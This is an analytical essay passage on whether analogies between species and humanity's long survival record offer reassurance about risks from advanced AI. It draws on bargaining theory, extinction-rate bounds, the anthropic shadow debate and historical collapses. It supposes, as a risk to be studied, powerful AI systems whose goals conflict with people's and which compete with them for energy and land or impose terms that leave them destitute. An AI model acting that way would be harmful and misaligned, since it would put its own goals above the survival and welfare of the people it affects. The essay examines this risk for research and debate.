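A more hopeful argument applies even if AI systems become powerful and have goals that conflict with people's. Powerful agents with conflicting goals often end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find rodents more easily near the group. People avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them, and rarely think about plankton. An AI system's greater ability needn't change this pattern, because it would make people easier to trade with or avoid as well as easier to destroy.

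The comparison is partly right, especially for the near future. Grace points out that an individual's power today comes mostly from access to a society's knowledge, trade and institutions. An AI system only somewhat more capable than a person would usually gain more by working within that society than by fighting it, and people could refuse to give it money or legal rights.

A count of peaceful relationships between species is a poor guide to how advanced AI would affect people, because most pairs of species have little to compete over. People and plankton coexist easily because people have no use for most of the open ocean. Monkeys in the Amazon lost habitat when ranchers wanted pasture, even though the ranchers were indifferent to them. An AI system that needed large amounts of energy and land would need resources that people need too.

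In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a standard model of bargaining to explain why wars happen. The model also shows what cooperation might be worth to the weaker side. Suppose two sides want a resource worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever wins. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 55 from a fight and the weaker side 35, so both would do better by splitting the resource 60 to 40. If the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 90 and the weaker side nothing. Both can still do better with a peaceful deal, but the stronger side won't accept one that leaves the weaker side with more than 10. The model predicts peace in both cases, but the terms in the second might leave people, as the weaker side, without enough to live on.

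Peace also requires promises that each side can believe, and Fearon showed that war can break out when the balance of power is shifting. A side that will be much stronger in ten years can't easily guarantee that it won't demand new terms then, so the other side has a reason to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

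## What a record of survival can prove

The never-in-control reply relies on the fact that people have survived for a very long time among forces they did not control. This record is strong evidence about natural dangers, and simple arithmetic shows how strong.

### A limit on natural extinction

Suppose humanity has the same chance *m* of dying out from natural causes every year. Its chance of lasting *T* years is then

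(1 − *m*)ᵀ

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated which yearly extinction risks are consistent with *Homo sapiens* having survived for 200,000 years or more. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, a species would have about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would be about 6 in 10 million. They conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, which are about 0.1% and 0.7% per century.

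A longer record gives a tighter limit. A fossil from Morocco may push the origin of the species back to 315,000 years ago, which would lower the first limit to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

This method has the great advantage of covering dangers that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require a list of them. The 10% is the chance that a species facing a risk of 1 in 87,000 would last this long, not the chance that the risk is that high. So someone with good independent reasons to expect a high risk could still reasonably believe in one after seeing the record.

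The method also assumes a constant risk. If the risk varied, the same arithmetic limits only its average over the whole period, and some centuries might have been very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the result against evidence that depends less on human survival. Even a high estimate from fossils puts the yearly extinction risk of a typical mammal species at only about 1 in 560,000. Hominin species lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every six million years.

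One estimate is that very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but they evidently don't usually kill everyone. People survived the largest of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

So the record gives the reply some support. Storms, droughts, changing ecosystems and evolving germs were all part of the natural background, and together they posed little risk of extinction in any one century. The record is much weaker evidence about markets, because they are newer. By the same 10% standard, the upper limit on the yearly risk is roughly 2.3 divided by the length of the record in years. That limit is about 1 in 4,300 for ten thousand years of farming, 1 in 130 for three hundred years of modern market economies, and 1 in 35 for eighty years with nuclear weapons. The true risks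 may be far lower, but we can't tell that from survival alone.

The limit also applies only to extinction. The species survived even though about half of all children died young for nearly all of those 200,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limit only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. A natural disease might now spread further because people travel more. The limit is still useful there, because anyone who gives such a disease a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous. The limit doesn't constrain estimates for wholly new dangers, such as nuclear war. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year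 was more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes together.

### Bostrom's doubts about progress

The reply usually claims that people not only survived but came to thrive. Bostrom calls a strong form of this idea the Panglossian view, after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, evolution has led from simple organisms to conscious, prosperous people, so we have good reason to expect biological, cultural and technological evolution to continue in a good direction.

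He objects that past success may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it appears, before anyone there can wonder about their origins. Everyone who does wonder will live on the remaining 0.1% and look back on an unbroken history of success. They would see the same history if life nearly always survived. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

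The selection effect is stronger for extinction than for misery, a difference that Bostrom's example does not show, because people would survive a long collapse in living standards and could record it. The fall in child mortality over the last two centuries is therefore less suspect as evidence than survival alone, although two centuries is a short record.

Bostrom also objects that a good trend can end even if it did not depend on luck. He imagines a future in which people can copy human minds into computers. To save money, the copies buy specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, and finally to make their decisions. Those who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be an enormously wealthy and complex society with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. Complexity and intelligence would have kept rising the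 whole time, so anyone who measured progress by them would see no break in the trend. Bostrom does not predict this outcome, but thinks the evidence supports agnosticism about where evolution leads.

### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to show in *Anthropic Shadow* how much the selection effect could distort estimates of risk. They use "shadow" for the disasters that nobody could find in their own past, because nobody would have survived to look.

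In their example, a giant eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in some long period, and people have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. People who used that frequency to estimate the danger would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and if nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however great the danger.

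Ćirković and colleagues expect this bias when a disaster could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and estimates rely on Earth's own history. Eruptions and asteroid impacts meet all three conditions, but a passing black hole doesn't, because astronomers can estimate that danger by surveying nearby stars.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. He agrees that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. But long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

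Suppose, for example, that people look back over 11 periods, find exactly one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. They again have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption.

| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
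| Both happen | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row alone favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow. But the first row favours the lower chance, 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1. Together, the two rows favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1, which is what someone would conclude about a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses. Thomas says the case for the shadow leaves out the first row, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

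The dispute is therefore over whether people may count their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed anything else. Thomas argues that they may. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where no eruption can kill anyone. Jill could have watched life on Earth end, so its survival is clearly evidence for her about eruptions. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no way for that to affect how often volcanoes erupt. He says the evidence people have is what matters, regardless of whether they could have had different evidence.

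This is persuasive, but it depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is still contested. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose treating a person as if she were drawn at random from all observers. Under their rule, a woman who knows only that she was born in Wales should raise her estimate of the Welsh share of the population, but her birthplace is not in itself evidence about the population's size.

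Suppose the universe contains a vast number of planets with the same chance of eruptions, and observers live only on those where life survived. Under a rule based only on the share of observers who see a given record, only the second row of the table would matter, and the shadow would return. If most observers lived on safe planets like Jill's, the first row would matter again. So the answer may depend on who else is in the universe, which nobody knows.

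The limit on natural extinction doesn't depend much on who is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that a species must reach some stage, such as writing or science, before it can study its own past. If a species can reach that stage early by luck, then in a very dangerous world only the species that get there fast will reach it. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years, while the stage typically takes a million years to reach. The few species that reach it will look back on about 1,000 years of history, not humanity's 200,000. In this model, the limits change by less than a factor of two even if science takes extremely long to reach on average.

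The limit fails only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, so that nobody could develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks their correction is unnecessary and would keep the original limit, because developing science at all is further evidence of a low risk.

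### Societies that collapsed

This kind of bias affects the record of a single society's collapse less, because outsiders usually survive to describe it. Around 1200 BCE the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, the Syrian port of Ugarit was permanently destroyed, and the Greeks lost writing for several centuries. Egypt survived, and Ramesses III had an account of the invaders carved on his temple walls.

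Norse farmers settled in Greenland around 985 and had disappeared by about 1500, after the climate cooled and the trade in walrus ivory declined. The last written news of them is of a wedding in 1408, which we know about because some of the guests later went to Iceland. The Inuit, who were much better equipped to hunt at sea and on the ice, remained in Greenland.

The record of living with uncontrolled processes looks much worse for individual societies than for the species as a whole. But this record has biases too. Historians tend to study societies that left stone ruins or writing, and a small band that starved may have left nothing to find. A people can also survive the collapse of its government. The Maya abandoned many of their southern cities in the ninth and tenth centuries, yet several million people speak Mayan languages today.

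Even famous cases can turn out to be wrong. For decades Rapa Nui (Easter Island) was the standard example of a people who ruined themselves by cutting down their trees. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported that the islanders' DNA showed no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. The well-documented crash came in the nineteenth century, when slave raids and imported diseases helped reduce the population to about 110.

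Humanity outlasted all these collapses because people survived elsewhere. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across a very wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Such a catastrophe is much less likely when societies are separate. If ten societies each have an independent 10% chance of collapsing in a given century, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same thing, the chance could be as high as 10%. Most of the human record comes from scattered societies, so it is weak evidence about a process that reaches everyone at once.

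### Which record applies to AI

Neanderthals also had a good survival record, having lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years, through several ice ages. TheFIXED calculation used for the human limit puts their yearly risk from familiar dangers at probably below 1 in 130,000. Modern humans spread through Europe about 45,000 years ago, and within roughly 5,000 years the Neanderthals were gone, apart from some DNA in people alive today. Researchers still argue over how much climate and small numbers contributed, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think modern humans and their close ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. The Neanderthals' record may have been good evidence that they could survive ice ages without showing whether they could survive a new competitor.

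To use the human record as evidence about AI, someone has to decide how likely it is that AI belongs with the processes that produced the record. Call that chance *q*. Then

total risk = *q* × (old risk) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if AI is unlike them)

Suppose *q* is 80%, the old processes carry almost no risk of catastrophe over the next century, and a process unlike them carries a 20% risk. The total risk is then about 4%. These figures are illustrative, but varying them shows which ones most affect the total.

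| Chance that AI is like the old processes | Total if the risk when unlike is 5% | Total if it is 20% | Total if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |

The table treats the old risk as zero. Replacing that zero with the upper limit on extinction risk, about 0.1% a century, raises the total risk from 4% to 4.09%. The limit from the two-million-year record of the whole genus gives 4.01%. A record ten times as long lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that AI is different.

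No amount of history with storms and ecosystems can settle *q*, because all of it comes from the old processes. Two people could agree on every fact about the past and still disagree about AI, if one thinks AI is like a market and the other thinks it is like a rival species. The relevant evidence is about AI itself, such as whether it pursues lasting goals and whether it needs people. Thomas defends the historical record where it applies, but also says there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

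A few safe years with AI would also be weak evidence. Suppose AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe per century, spread evenly, if it were unlike these systems. Ten years without a catastrophe would then raise *q* from 80% to only about 80.4%. The increase would be even smaller if the danger came only with more capable AI than was in use during those ten years.

Physicists found a better answer to a similar problem when some people feared that particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, in collisions far more energetic than any that colliders would produce in the near future. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so its survival proves nothing. They prefer a method by Max Tegmark and Bostrom,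 which uses the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimate that the natural rate of such disasters is below one in a billion a year.

Ćirković and colleagues accept that nature produces far more of these collisions than any conceivable collider could. That makes it reasonable to apply the natural record to colliders, since in both cases particles collide at energies physicists can measure. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how closely an AI system resembles a market or a storm.
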